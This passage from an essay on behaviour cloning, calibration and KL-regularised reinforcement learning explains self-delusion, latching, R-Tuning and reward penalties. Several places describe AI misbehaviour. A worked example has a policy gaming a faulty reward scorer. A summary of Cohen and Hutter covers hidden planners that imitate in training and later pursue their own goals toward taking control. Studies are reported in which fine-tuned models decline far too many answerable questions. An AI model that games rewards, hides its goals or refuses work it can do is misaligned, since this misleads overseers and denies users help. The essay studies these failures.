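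Li and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student takes every turn, with the same larger teacher. It raised the smaller student to 23.4 per cent, only half a point above cloning. They attribute this to the weak student's early attempts, which soon go so badly that the teacher's comments are of little use. A form of reinforcement learning did worse than cloning, but they ran it on only 293 problems, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. All of these studies measured solved problems, which doesn't show whether an agent that recovers better from its mistakes is also better at telling when it has made one.

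### The prize and the frog

The other difficulty, self-delusion, can mislead even a clone that predicts the demonstrator perfectly. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. Someone records many rounds, with the prize equally often in each box, and trains a model on the expert's choices and the results. In the recordings, nothing before the expert's choice indicates where the prize is.

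The model predicts the expert well. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and adds this choice to its history. Nothing in the history distinguishes the choice from one the expert made, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

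Let θ be the prize's location, a the choice of box, and o what the chooser then observes. If the expert made the choice, the choice is evidence about θ, and Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a),

where the sum runs over the possible locations θ′. If the model made the choice without knowing θ, the choice is an intervention, written do(a), and the right formula is

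P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a).

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have made this choice with the prize at θ. Before the box is opened there is no o, so its term drops out. With the factor, the probability that the prize is in box 1 after choosing box 1 is (½ × 1)/(½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1. Without it, the probability stays at ½, and so does the chance of a prize.

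If the box then turns out to hold a frog, the first formula gives zero divided by zero, because the expert never found one. The clone is also in a situation that no recording covers, which is the problem DAgger addresses.

The same self-delusion occurs in the parcel clerk's clone. Suppose it has told a customer "north" at random, and the customer asks whether it is sure. The clerk always answered yes to this question, because the clerk had looked at the screen. The clone therefore also says yes, treating its own guess as information. Measuring calibration one reply at a time would miss this error, because it arises across the whole conversation.

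Ortega and colleagues point out that a language model's history contains both observations (the user's words) and interventions (the model's own earlier words), but a model trained only to continue human text handles them alike. They illustrate this with an invented fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has told it twice that the menu is tacos.

Since the two formulas differ only in P(a | θ), they agree whenever that factor is the same for every θ still possible. This happens if the clone can see the fact the expert used, or if the expert would have acted the same way whatever that fact was. The formulas also nearly agree if the observations alone soon settle θ. For example, the problem disappears if the customer pastes in a tracking page that names the depot. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small in many practical domains for this reason.

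### Removing the delusion in training

Where the hidden fact does matter, training can still teach the model not to treat its own choices as evidence about that fact. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model picks an action and the task continues from that action. The expert, who knows θ, says what they would have done, and training raises the probability of the expert's action. Only the model's action stays in the history. Because the model chose its past actions without knowing θ, they are not evidence about θ, and training does not teach the model to treat them as such. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns to use the second formula.

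In practice this is very close to DAgger, as they note, but the reasons for doing it differ. DAgger is usually meant to cover unfamiliar situations, and its advantage shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the expert everywhere. The delusion, however, would remain even in a cloned model with unlimited data and capacity.

Recordings alone can't supply this training. Suppose the expert in a recording opened box 1 and the model picks box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 can't fill the gap, because the prize was in box 2 that time. Even a collection that contained every possible sequence would have this defect. Ortega and colleagues conclude that offline training needs some assumption about what the hidden fact is, and they leave how to build one in as an open problem.

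### Latching

In tasks with many steps, self-delusion tends to appear as latching, in which the clone repeats an earlier action whatever the results. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The model has to imitate this expert without being told which machine is best.

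Suppose the model tries machine 3 first and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, so the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20 per cent to about 8. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, that choice multiplies the odds of machine 3 against each other machine by six, while the loss divides them by only three. The probability therefore rises to 33 per cent after the loss, and another loss on machine 3 would raise it again.

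Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. When the model counted its own plays as evidence, it mostly settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end of all three runs.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this far more widely. In their version, each machine gives a signal of whether it was the right one. The signal is wrong with one fixed probability, and the expert picks a wrong machine with another. They varied both probabilities, using five machines, 2,000 plays and 100 trials per setting, and compared two learners that computed exact probabilities from the full history. The only difference was that one counted its own plays as evidence. That learner stands for cloning,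 or offline imitation, and the other for online imitation.

The online learner matched the expert in every setting except where the signal was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The offline learner matched it in some settings and failed completely in others, with sharp boundaries between the two. Where it failed, it chose a machine at random, stayed with it for all 2,000 plays, and was right one time in five.

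A little arithmetic suggests why the boundaries are so sharp. If the expert is right 90 per cent of the time, it plays the right machine 36 times as often as any particular wrong one. Each play the learner makes therefore multiplies the odds for that machine by 36. If the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, a "wrong" signal divides them by only 9, and the learner's confidence in a bad machine keeps growing. If the signal is right 99 per cent of the time, a "wrong" signal divides them by 99, and the learner soon moves on. A small change in the signal decides which effect wins, and 2,000 plays turn a slight imbalance into near certainty. (A less accurate expert makes latching less likely, for the same reason.)

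Swamy and colleagues also prove a general result for tasks where a hidden fact stays fixed and the history eventually reveals it. They bound the gap between the expert's and the learner's average reward per step as the task's length goes to infinity. For online imitation, the gap is at most H times the learner's long-run error, where H is the most reward the expert can lose in recovering from any one mistake. If the long-run error is zero, the gap is zero regardless of early mistakes. For cloning, the bound is the sum of all the learner's errors from the start, which may be large even if errors become very rare.

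A weaker guarantee doesn't prove worse performance, so they add an example in which cloning fails. A learner walks along a cliff and steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error rate falls toward zero, but its chance of still being on the cliff after n steps is 1/(n + 1), so it almost certainly falls eventually and earns nothing afterwards. But nobody can recover from this fall, so H is as large as the whole task and the online guarantee doesn't help either. The slot machines are a fairer comparison because a bad play there does no lasting harm.

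In a simulated running task, the expert was given a target speed, while the learner was told only whether its own speed was above or below the target. Giving a clone the last five steps of history lowered its score, even though the history should have helped it work out the target. DAgger showed no such sharp drop. Swamy and colleagues report only four runs per method, but the results go in the direction their theory predicts.

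Some cases of latching involve no hidden information. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a clone that learns to drive from a person. People who are braking usually keep braking, so the clone relies on the previous action to predict the next one. After one mistaken touch of the brake, the car keeps braking. De Haan and colleagues had earlier called this a confusion about causes. Spencer and colleagues reply that the clone could see everything relevant, so it would have learned the right rule with enough data and a flexible enough model. If they are right, better data can fix the braking car, unlike the model that opens the wrong box, which no quantity of ordinary recordings can fix.

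### What acting during training repairs

Online imitation does teach a learner to recover from its mistakes, with evidence ranging from racing games to software agents. It also lets the learner use feedback that a clone would override. Both matter for calibration, because a clone that latches onto its earlier actions grows more confident in them as evidence against them accumulates.

It does much less for the first uninformed choice. In the prize-or-frog problem, a model using the correct formula calculates that its chance is one half, and still opens a box. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee is designed to exclude early mistakes. That is reasonable over 2,000 plays on a slot machine, but in a chat with a parcel company, a mistaken first reply may send the customer across the city.

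Suppose the company did use DAgger. The clone says "north" at random, the customer asks whether it is sure, and the company asks the clerk how to reply. The clerk looks at the screen. Half the time the right reply is "yes", and half the time it is "no, sorry, it's at the south depot". The clone learns to give each reply half the time, which is policy averaging again, in a situation that the clone reached by itself. This is better than always saying "yes", and it now predicts the clerk accurately, but the clone is still guessing and still sounds as if it had looked. Once the customer reports that the parcel wasn't at the north depot, the clone can learn to say "south", because the conversation now contains the information that the clerk gets from the screen. It never learns to say "let me check", since the clerk has no reason to suggest it.

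DAgger also takes up the demonstrator's time, because someone has to say what they would do in situations they aren't controlling. Spencer and colleagues point out that this is hard for a person who has to give steering corrections without feeling the car respond. A stronger language model can answer at every turn instead, as Li and colleagues' teacher did, but only if such a model is available.

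Spencer and colleagues argue that many tasks can be learned without putting questions to the expert. If the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, enough recordings are sufficient, and they found that the usual test tasks were of this kind. If it can't, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the learner will reach, the existing recordings and an accurate simulator can be enough. The learner needs an expert to consult only when the model can't represent the expert's behaviour exactly and the learner also reaches situations the expert never visits. Swamy and colleagues' guarantees likewise cover methods that compare the learner's behaviour with the recordings while it acts, without further questions to the expert, though these methods still need somewhere safe for the learner to practise.

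Cohen (2021) considers a setting with no practice runs and no resets, and builds asking for help into the policy. His imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If there are two actions and its cautious estimate for each is 0.4, it asks one time in five. Nobody has to demonstrate asking for help. But the imitator asks because it is unsure what the demonstrator would do. If it had learned from the messages alone that the clerk says "north" exactly half the time, it would no longer be unsure about that and would stop asking, even though it still wouldn't know where the parcel was.

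## The view that cloning is sound if the data are right

Defenders of cloning reply that both faults lie in the data. They argue that a clone with the demonstrator's information and enough good examples should do about as well as the demonstrator, so developers should fix the data and keep the method. Some also argue that training a policy to copy a person is safer than training it to maximise a score.

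### Why longer tasks need not require more recordings

Foster and colleagues supply the theory. Their main assumption is that the demonstrator's policy is among those the learner can choose from. For a neural network, this means that some setting of the weights reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly from the network's inputs alone.

Suppose a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and a candidate policy departs from the demonstrator at least once in 1 per cent of episodes. Each recording then has a 1 per cent chance of showing a difference, so the candidate matches all of 500 recordings with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. This probability doesn't depend on the number of steps in an episode. Even if the candidate matches every recording, it behaves exactly like the demonstrator in 99 per cent of episodes, so on average it loses at most 1 per cent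 of the maximum total reward for an episode.

The general bound for such demonstrators holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

lost reward ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ)/n,

where R is the most an episode can pay, N is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recordings. With a million candidates, δ of 5 per cent and R of 1, 14,000 recordings limit the loss to 0.01, whether the task lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

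The older εT² bound multiplies two worst cases that don't occur together. If a clone's errors are spread across many episodes, longer episodes make the clone more likely to fail, but they also make a bad candidate easier to detect in training. When each step can give a reward of up to 1, R equals the task's length T, and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². Foster and colleagues also prove that no online method can improve on this for every set of candidates, even when mistakes are easy to undo.

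This result holds only if the policy uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, ln N grows with T and online training can help again. When demonstrators vary their actions, halving the loss can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many.

Foster and colleagues trained clones with the same network design as their demonstrators, so the main assumption was guaranteed to hold. The loss did not grow with the task's length for a simulated walking figure or for the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy.

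If even the best candidate policy differs from the demonstrator at a rate of ε per step, the bound for simple cloning gains a term RTε that more data cannot remove. When R equals T, the term becomes T²ε, which brings back the quadratic bound. Measuring the mismatch more strictly, over whole episodes, avoids the extra factor of T.

Gao's overconfident clones all violate the main assumption, because the parcel clerk's clone lacks the screen and the bookkeeper's clone can't do her sums. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the example of a driver who reacts to a tail light that the drone footage doesn't record. A clone that knows more than its demonstrator can satisfy the assumption, but the theorem guarantees only that it will do nearly as well as the demonstrator.

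Foster and colleagues also describe a case where exploring helps. They add one state to a task. The demonstrator never visits it, but it reveals which demonstrator the learner is copying. Cloning can't use this state and DAgger doesn't deliberately visit it, but a learner that does can identify the right policy almost at once. The light switch in Weihs and colleagues' dark grid had a similar use.

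### Demonstrations that contain mistakes

A developer usually wants the demonstrator's skill without the mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who acts well with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts according to some noise. The learner sees this noisy behaviour but must match the clean version. The paper proves that in the worst case the number of recordings an offline learner needs grows as (1 − η)^(−T).

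For example, suppose that any slip takes the demonstrator off the route for good. A recording then shows what to do at the last step only if no slip came before it. With a 5 per cent error rate at each step, about one recording in 169 has no slips in a 100-step task, and about one in 28,500 in a 200-step task. An online learner can follow the route itself without slipping and ask the demonstrator what to do at the last step as often as it likes. Each answer still has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, but a few repetitions are enough to identify the right action. The number of rounds that Sriraman and colleagues' online algorithm needs grows at most with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length quadruples this limit.

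This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem. Cloning can still learn the noisy demonstrator efficiently, slips included, but it can't cheaply recover the clean one.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this with small models trained to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The demonstrator erred on each token with probability 0.2, and after its first error it wrote only random tokens. Cloning learned nothing, even with more than a million demonstrations, while their online method reached perfect accuracy. When the demonstrator made no errors, cloning learned fastest.

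Standard on-policy distillation also has the student act during training, but it samples the student's actions at random, and it learned nothing from the noisy demonstrator. The successful version had the student take its most probable action at every step, which kept random slips out of its attempts. The proofs for the general case assume that the learner knows how often the demonstrator errs and in what way. Without that knowledge, Sriraman and colleagues have a guarantee only for demonstrators whose correct action never varies and whose errors are spread over many actions.

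### Matching what the demonstrator and the clone know

The obvious remedy for missing information is to record it and give it to the clone when it is used, though Gao warned that designers might forget something. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a version for question answering that allows for information that is still missing. The trainer adds retrieved text to each training prompt, and the model learns to answer correctly when it can and to decline when it can't answer even with the text.

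Demonstrators can also be given less information. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people play maze games while seeing only their character's immediate surroundings, and had others guide a robot to insert a peg without seeing the shape of the hole. These demonstrators had to explore, and clones trained on their behaviour did better on new mazes and pegs than clones of fully informed people. The paper's bound on a clone's loss on new tasks includes a term that grows with √(I/m), where I measures how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated.

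Their clones had full information throughout, so the experiments test how well behaviour carries over to new tasks and don't directly test a clone that lacks information. But the same idea would help the parcel company, because a clerk whose screen was switched off would have to say "let me check". This works only for information the designers know to hide.

### Relabelling by what the model knows

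Developers cannot directly observe the relevant knowledge when it is inside the model, so they have to test for it. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this.

1. Take a set of questions with known answers, and have the model answer them before fine-tuning.
2. Put the questions it gets right in one set and those it gets wrong in another.
3. Add "I am sure" after the correct answer in the first set, and "I am unsure" after the correct answer in the second. In a variant, replace the second set's answers with phrases such as "It is not known".
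4. Fine-tune the model on the result in the usual way.

The last step is ordinary cloning. The demonstrator is now an artificial one whose confidence follows the model's own record.

The labels therefore suit only the model that took the test. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B answered 38 per cent of one set of factual questions correctly and LLaMA-13B answered 42 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the figures were 27 and 41 per cent. Training the larger model on the smaller one's labels would teach it to deny knowledge it has, while the reverse would teach the smaller model to guess, which is Gao's original problem. Cheng Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KARL* that labels can also go out of date during training, because the model's ability to answer changes while the labels stay fixed.

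In the variant that replaces answers, LLaMA-13B answered 44 per cent of the factual questions and got 87 per cent of those right. The same model after ordinary fine-tuning answered everything and got 67 per cent right. Out of 100 questions, relabelling gives about 38 right answers and 6 wrong ones, against 67 and 33 for ordinary fine-tuning. If a right answer gains one point and a mistake loses one, the two models score almost the same, at about 33 points each. Relabelling helps when mistakes are penalised more heavily. If a mistake loses three points, as with a confidence threshold of 0.75, the relabelled model scores about 21 and the other about −34.

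Much of what the variant loses is knowledge that the model could have gained. LLaMA-13B improved from 42 to 67 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, but the variant teaches it to decline the questions it first got wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this discards useful answers, so their main method keeps them. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better with that method than with ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain doesn't come only from declining more often.

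A lucky guess also counts as knowledge. Suppose the parcel clone says "north" in every conversation when the company tests it. The company keeps "north" where the clerk said so, and writes "let me check" in the other half. The messages don't distinguish the two halves, so the retrained clone gives each reply half the time. Wrong answers fall from half of all replies to a quarter, but when the clone does name a depot, it is still right only half the time. (Reinforcement learning would at least now have a "let me check" to strengthen.)

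The same thing seems to have happened in Zhang and colleagues' results. OpenLLaMA-3B, the weakest model they used, got 21 per cent of the four-option MMLU questions right before fine-tuning, which is no better than chance. After fine-tuning on the relabelled data, it still answered 6 per cent of the questions and got 22 per cent of those right.

Testing each question several times helps only if the standard is strict enough. Cheng Gao and colleagues describe a common rule that counts a question as known if any of several sampled answers is right. With eight samples, a clone choosing between two depots at random would fail that test on only one question in 256. If the rule required at least nine right answers out of ten, the clone would pass on only about one question in 93.

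Models can also learn to decline far too often. Cheng Gao and colleagues applied R-Tuning to Llama-3.1-8B on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced wrong answers from 60 to 18 per cent, but it also reduced right answers from 40 to 25 per cent. The R-Tuned model declined 88 per cent of a set of multiple-choice science questions, although the original model had answered 82 per cent of these correctly.

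Tests with only unanswerable questions would miss this problem. On three such sets, R-Tuning's models declined between 87 and 99 per cent of the questions, but a model that declined everything would have scored 100. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of training data matched to a model's knowledge, has a better design, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align, a set of models that other researchers had fine-tuned to decline whenever retrieved documents don't contain the answer. The 7-billion-parameter version correctly declined 90 per cent of unanswerable questions, up from 57 per cent, but attempted only 43 per cent of the answerable ones. DeclineCraft concludes that this kind of fine-tuning trades one ability for the other without improving the balance. The comparison is somewhat harsh on Trust-Align, because DeclineCraft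 also lets models answer from their own knowledge, which Trust-Align's training labels didn't reflect.

### The safety of copying people

The third argument for cloning is that a perfect copy of its user does nothing the user wouldn't do. For example, it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. Paul Christiano grants in the Arbital essay *Against mimicry* that this is a simple and robust advantage.

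*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends imitation learning on the grounds that an advanced imitator should imitate people well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they gained it. A program that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome needs an unusually careful argument.

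Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that imitators could be dangerous. In most of them, something inside the imitator pursues its own ends. According to one, a program that can imitate human planning must contain a planner, which would discover that taking control serves its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that the program needs to model the rather lazy planning people actually do, and that it can compute a plan without carrying it out. In another argument, a hidden planner imitates faithfully during training and pursues its own goals later. They answer that the planner's only useful work in training would be to approve each imitation. A component that always output "yes" would do that equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this reply depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive. They think reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead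 are much more dangerous, because they are trained to be competent, not to resemble people.

### The robot that cannot match the human

Christiano objects that a machine often can't copy a person exactly, and the closest copy may be useless. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. In the other 5 per cent, the pile collapses. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

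Let q be the probability that the robot stacks the blocks slowly, so that it fails with probability 1 − q. The person never stacks slowly and the robot can never stack in 3 seconds, so they do the same thing only when both fail. This has probability 0.05(1 − q), which is highest when q is zero. The KL divergence averaged over the robot's actions is lowest when q is zero, at ln 20, or about 3, and is infinite for any other q. Averaged over the person's actions, as in cloning, the divergence is infinite for every q, because the robot can never stack in 3 seconds. But the only part of the cloning score that depends on q is 0.05 ln(1 − q), which is also highest when q is zero. By all these measures, the robot copies the person best when it always fails.

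The result holds even if the person is occasionally slow. If the person took 10 seconds once in 1,000 attempts, cloning would set q to 0.001/0.051, and the robot would still fail 98 per cent of the time. The designers want a robot that always stacks slowly, but neither the data nor the loss favours it.

The same assumption fails here, because the person's policy isn't among those available to the robot. This limits the safety argument but doesn't refute it. The robot that always fails does only what the person sometimes does, but it fails 20 times as often. Similarly, the clerk might have said any of the parcel clone's sentences, but would never have said "north" without looking.

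Cloning doesn't strictly guarantee even the narrower claim. A clone that gives 1 per cent of its probability at each step to actions the person never takes adds only about 0.01 nats per record to its log loss, yet over 100 steps it has a 63 per cent chance of taking at least one such action. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion can still hold, because stray errors are very unlikely to add up to a successful plan for taking control. But it offers little assurance against ordinary mistakes, including confident wrong answers.

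As a fallback, Christiano suggests that the robot maximise either how well it achieves the outcome the person seems to want, or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. Both objectives would favour stacking the blocks slowly. He calls this approach sensible but would still like to repair direct imitation, because maximisation has its own problems.

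## The proposal to clone first, then reinforce with a penalty toward human behaviour

Developers of language models first train a model to copy people, then use reinforcement learning to maximise a score, often with a penalty for deviating from the cloned model.

Cloning is a cheap way to get most of the competence. Gao notes that training from scratch by reinforcement learning would be exorbitantly expensive in many domains. Reinforcement learning then discourages unwarranted confidence. A policy that answers when it should ask, or asks when it should answer, gets less reward than it could, so Gao argues that reward is highest when the policy is calibrated. This holds only if mistakes lower the reward enough, and many reward functions encourage guessing. The penalty keeps the policy close to human behaviour, which leaves it less room to exploit the faults that the reward function will have.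 Gao did not consider the matter settled, because the combination could have the problems of both methods, of either, or of neither, depending on how far the designers let reinforcement learning go.

### The objective and its optimum

Let π₀ be the base policy, here the clone, and let r(a) be the reward for action a in a given situation. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

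where β is a positive number that the designers choose. It sets the price of each unit of divergence. The best policy is

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

To see why, write the objective as a single sum over actions, Σ π(a)[r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a))]. Since r(a) equals β log exp(r(a)/β), the bracket is −β log[π(a)/(π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β))]. The denominator inside the logarithm is Z·π*(a), so the whole objective equals

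β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. *Terminal-RSI* (2026) gives the same identity for whole sequences of actions.

The optimum is easier to read as odds. For any two actions a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Training multiplies the clone's odds between two actions by a factor that depends on their difference in reward. When the penalty weight β is large, this factor is close to one and the policy stays near the clone, but as β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the actions with the highest reward. In a language model, the penalty is usually computed token by token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, while the reward model's score arrives only at the end of the response.

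In the earlier example of a fact with four possible values, an uninformed answer earns −1.25 on average, asking earns 0.9, and the clone asks 5 per cent of the time. The best policy asks 31 per cent of the time when β is 1, 80 per cent when β is 0.5, and almost always when β is 0.25.

Suppose that the model can answer other questions correctly, and that the clone's rate of asking on them is again 5 per cent. Answering these questions earns 1, so with β at 0.5 the same reward lowers the rate of asking to about 4 per cent. Nobody had to label which questions the model could answer. The network does need some internal signal of whether it can answer correctly, because otherwise it can't treat the two kinds of question differently.

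### Behaviours and their boundaries

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account of this division of labour in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. He described a language model as storing facts from its first training and learning how to use them through fine-tuning. If the trainer adds the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi", and the model already knows this, it learns to give correct answers. If the trainer adds a question about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never met the answer, it learns to produce a title it doesn't know. Correct answers in the training data can therefore teach the model to make things up, while training it to say it doesn't know something it does know can teach it to withhold knowledge.

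The people who write the answers seldom know which case they are in. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on a larger model's responses, because the larger model has learned more facts. He predicted that small models trained this way would hallucinate more often.

His remedy was to teach the behaviours themselves by cloning, with some demonstrations in which the speaker expresses doubt, challenges a false premise or admits an error. Cloning can teach a model how to do these things but not when, because the right moment depends on what that model knows. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model when to do them. R-Tuning tries to teach this with labels fixed before training, which can go out of date as the model learns. A reward avoids this problem because it scores what the current model does.

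Schulman also described why the second stage was hard in practice. A long answer often mixes true and false statements, or contains a single error in a hundred lines of code. OpenAI's reward model at the time did not usefully measure how much better or more accurate one answer was than another. The people ranking answers sometimes lacked the information to check a statement, so the reward favoured what sounded right. The penalty is supposed to limit the effect of this kind of fault in the reward.

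### From control theory to language models

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective, including its penalty, to work on optimal control by Kappen and by Todorov in the 2000s. Optimal control is the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied this method to a network that had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note. Its melodies wandered and had no structure. The researchers kept a frozen copy of the network, rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory, and penalised it for diverging from the frozen one. Earlier combinations of cloning and reinforcement learning had used cloning only as a starting point, and reinforcement learning then overwrote what the network had learned from data. The researchers wanted to preserve that learning because hand-written rewards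 often can't be fully trusted, and no list of musical rules captures what makes a tune good. Listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing than the original network's. In a second application, the method produced a higher share of chemically valid molecules.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to language models trained on human preferences. As Lambert recounts, they chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β by at most 2 per cent after each update, raising it when the policy had drifted too far from the base policy and lowering it when the policy was too close. Runs with different random seeds then ended up at about the same distance from the base policy, which made them comparable. Later developers mostly went back to a small fixed β.

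### Agents anchored to human players

Most language models start from a base policy trained on a mixture of human writing and other models' output. Some game-playing programs follow the proposal more closely, since their base policy is cloned from recorded human play.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that clones of strong players are weaker than the players themselves. A chess program trained on the games of people rated between 1900 and 1999 seemed to play below that level, except in very fast games where nobody has time to plan. The researchers added a search that looks ahead for good moves but is penalised for departing from the clone. With suitable settings, the program won most of its games against the clone and also predicted human moves slightly better, at 54.3 per cent against 53.2. A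 program that plans a little resembles people more than one that only copies their moves, because people also plan.

They then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need each other's help. In the version they used, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. A moderate penalty gave an agent that predicted human moves as well as the clone did and scored about 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against six copies of it. A much weaker penalty gave a stronger agent, which scored higher and predicted human moves better than search with no penalty.

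*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why self-play alone can fail in games that need cooperation. A program can become superhuman at chess by playing only itself, because good play against a perfect opponent is safe against everyone. But a game that needs cooperation has many possible conventions, and self-play may settle on ones that no person uses. An earlier agent trained without human data was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself. Starting self-play from a policy cloned from human play helped, but the policy still drifted away from human conventions.

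Their own agent, Diplodocus, kept a penalty toward the clone throughout training. They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six anonymous humans. The two versions had the highest average scores of all players with more than two games, and came first and third in a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength.

The reward in these experiments was the game's own score, so nobody had to guess what the designers wanted. The problem was that the agent trained against copies of itself, and its score against them was only a proxy for its score against people. The penalty worked by keeping the simulated players humanlike. Diplodocus used a range of penalties to model the other players but applied a low one to its own moves. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a penalty toward human behaviour can preserve something the reward leaves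 out, but much weaker evidence that it stops a policy from exploiting a faulty scorer. Neither paper's main results concern calibration.

### When the reward has a fault

A small addition to the four-value example shows what the penalty does against a faulty scorer. Suppose the clone uses a certain form of words once in 10,000 replies, and the scorer mistakes it for an excellent answer and awards 5 points. It is actually as useless as a wrong answer, so its true reward is −2. The formula for the optimum then gives these policies:

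| Policy | Asks | Answers | Games the reward | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 5% | 95% | 0.01% | −1.14 | −1.14 |
| β = 2 | 13% | 86% | 0.2% | −0.95 | −0.96 |
| β = 1 | 30% | 66% | 4% | −0.38 | −0.63 |
| β = 0.75 | 39% | 42% | 19% | 0.75 | −0.55 |
| β = 0.5 | 12% | 3% | 85% | 4.33 | −1.64 |

As β falls, the policy at first asks more often, which is the repair the designers wanted, reaching a peak of about 39 per cent near β = 0.75. Below that, it increasingly gives the gamed answer instead, and by 0.5 it is worse than the clone it started from. Without the gamed answer, the policy would have asked 80 per cent of the time at β = 0.5.

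Asking is the most common of the three behaviours only while β lies between about 0.66 and 0.73. No value of β raises the true reward above about −0.53, although always asking would earn 0.9. The designers can't find the best β by watching the proxy reward, because it rises all the way down the table. They would need a separate measure of the true reward, and if they had a good one they could train on it. Gao predicted that tuning the penalty would probably not be enough, and that if it did work, the result would be very sensitive to β. Both predictions hold in this example, but its numbers are invented. A milder fault or a rarer gamed answer would leave a wider range of safe settings.

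### Charging for some changes and not others

Gao was pessimistic because the standard penalty treats calibration repairs like any other change. Gao is right that the penalty depends only on how much an action's probability changes, not on what the action means. But raising an action to a given frequency incurs a larger penalty if the action was rarer to begin with. Raising the rate of asking from 5 to 80 per cent, while reducing all other actions proportionally, produces a KL divergence of about 1.9 nats. Raising the gamed answer from 0.01 to 80 per cent produces about 6.9 nats, more than three times as much.

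In the example, that advantage exists only because the clone asks fairly often and games the reward very rarely. The penalty does little to stop a clone that already games the reward often. For example, if customers give the parcel clone's guesses five stars, the reward and the penalty both favour the guessing that the designers want to remove.

Gao wanted a different measure of distance, one that would penalise fixing calibration only lightly and any other change very heavily. He suggested it as something to try, without giving a formula. One could be based on a standard property of KL divergence. *Rate or Fate?*, a 2026 study of training with unreliable rewards, sorts a model's possible outputs into good and bad and splits the divergence into parts. One part measures how far the share of bad outputs has moved, and the others measure how the probabilities have moved within each group.

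The penalty splits in the same way for any grouping, and designers could give each part its own β. Suppose one group contains asking and the four ordinary answers, and the other contains everything else. If β is 2 for moving probability between the groups and 0.2 for moving it within the first, the best policy asks more than 99 per cent of the time and games the reward about 0.1 per cent of the time. Its true reward is close to 0.9, well above what any single β achieves.

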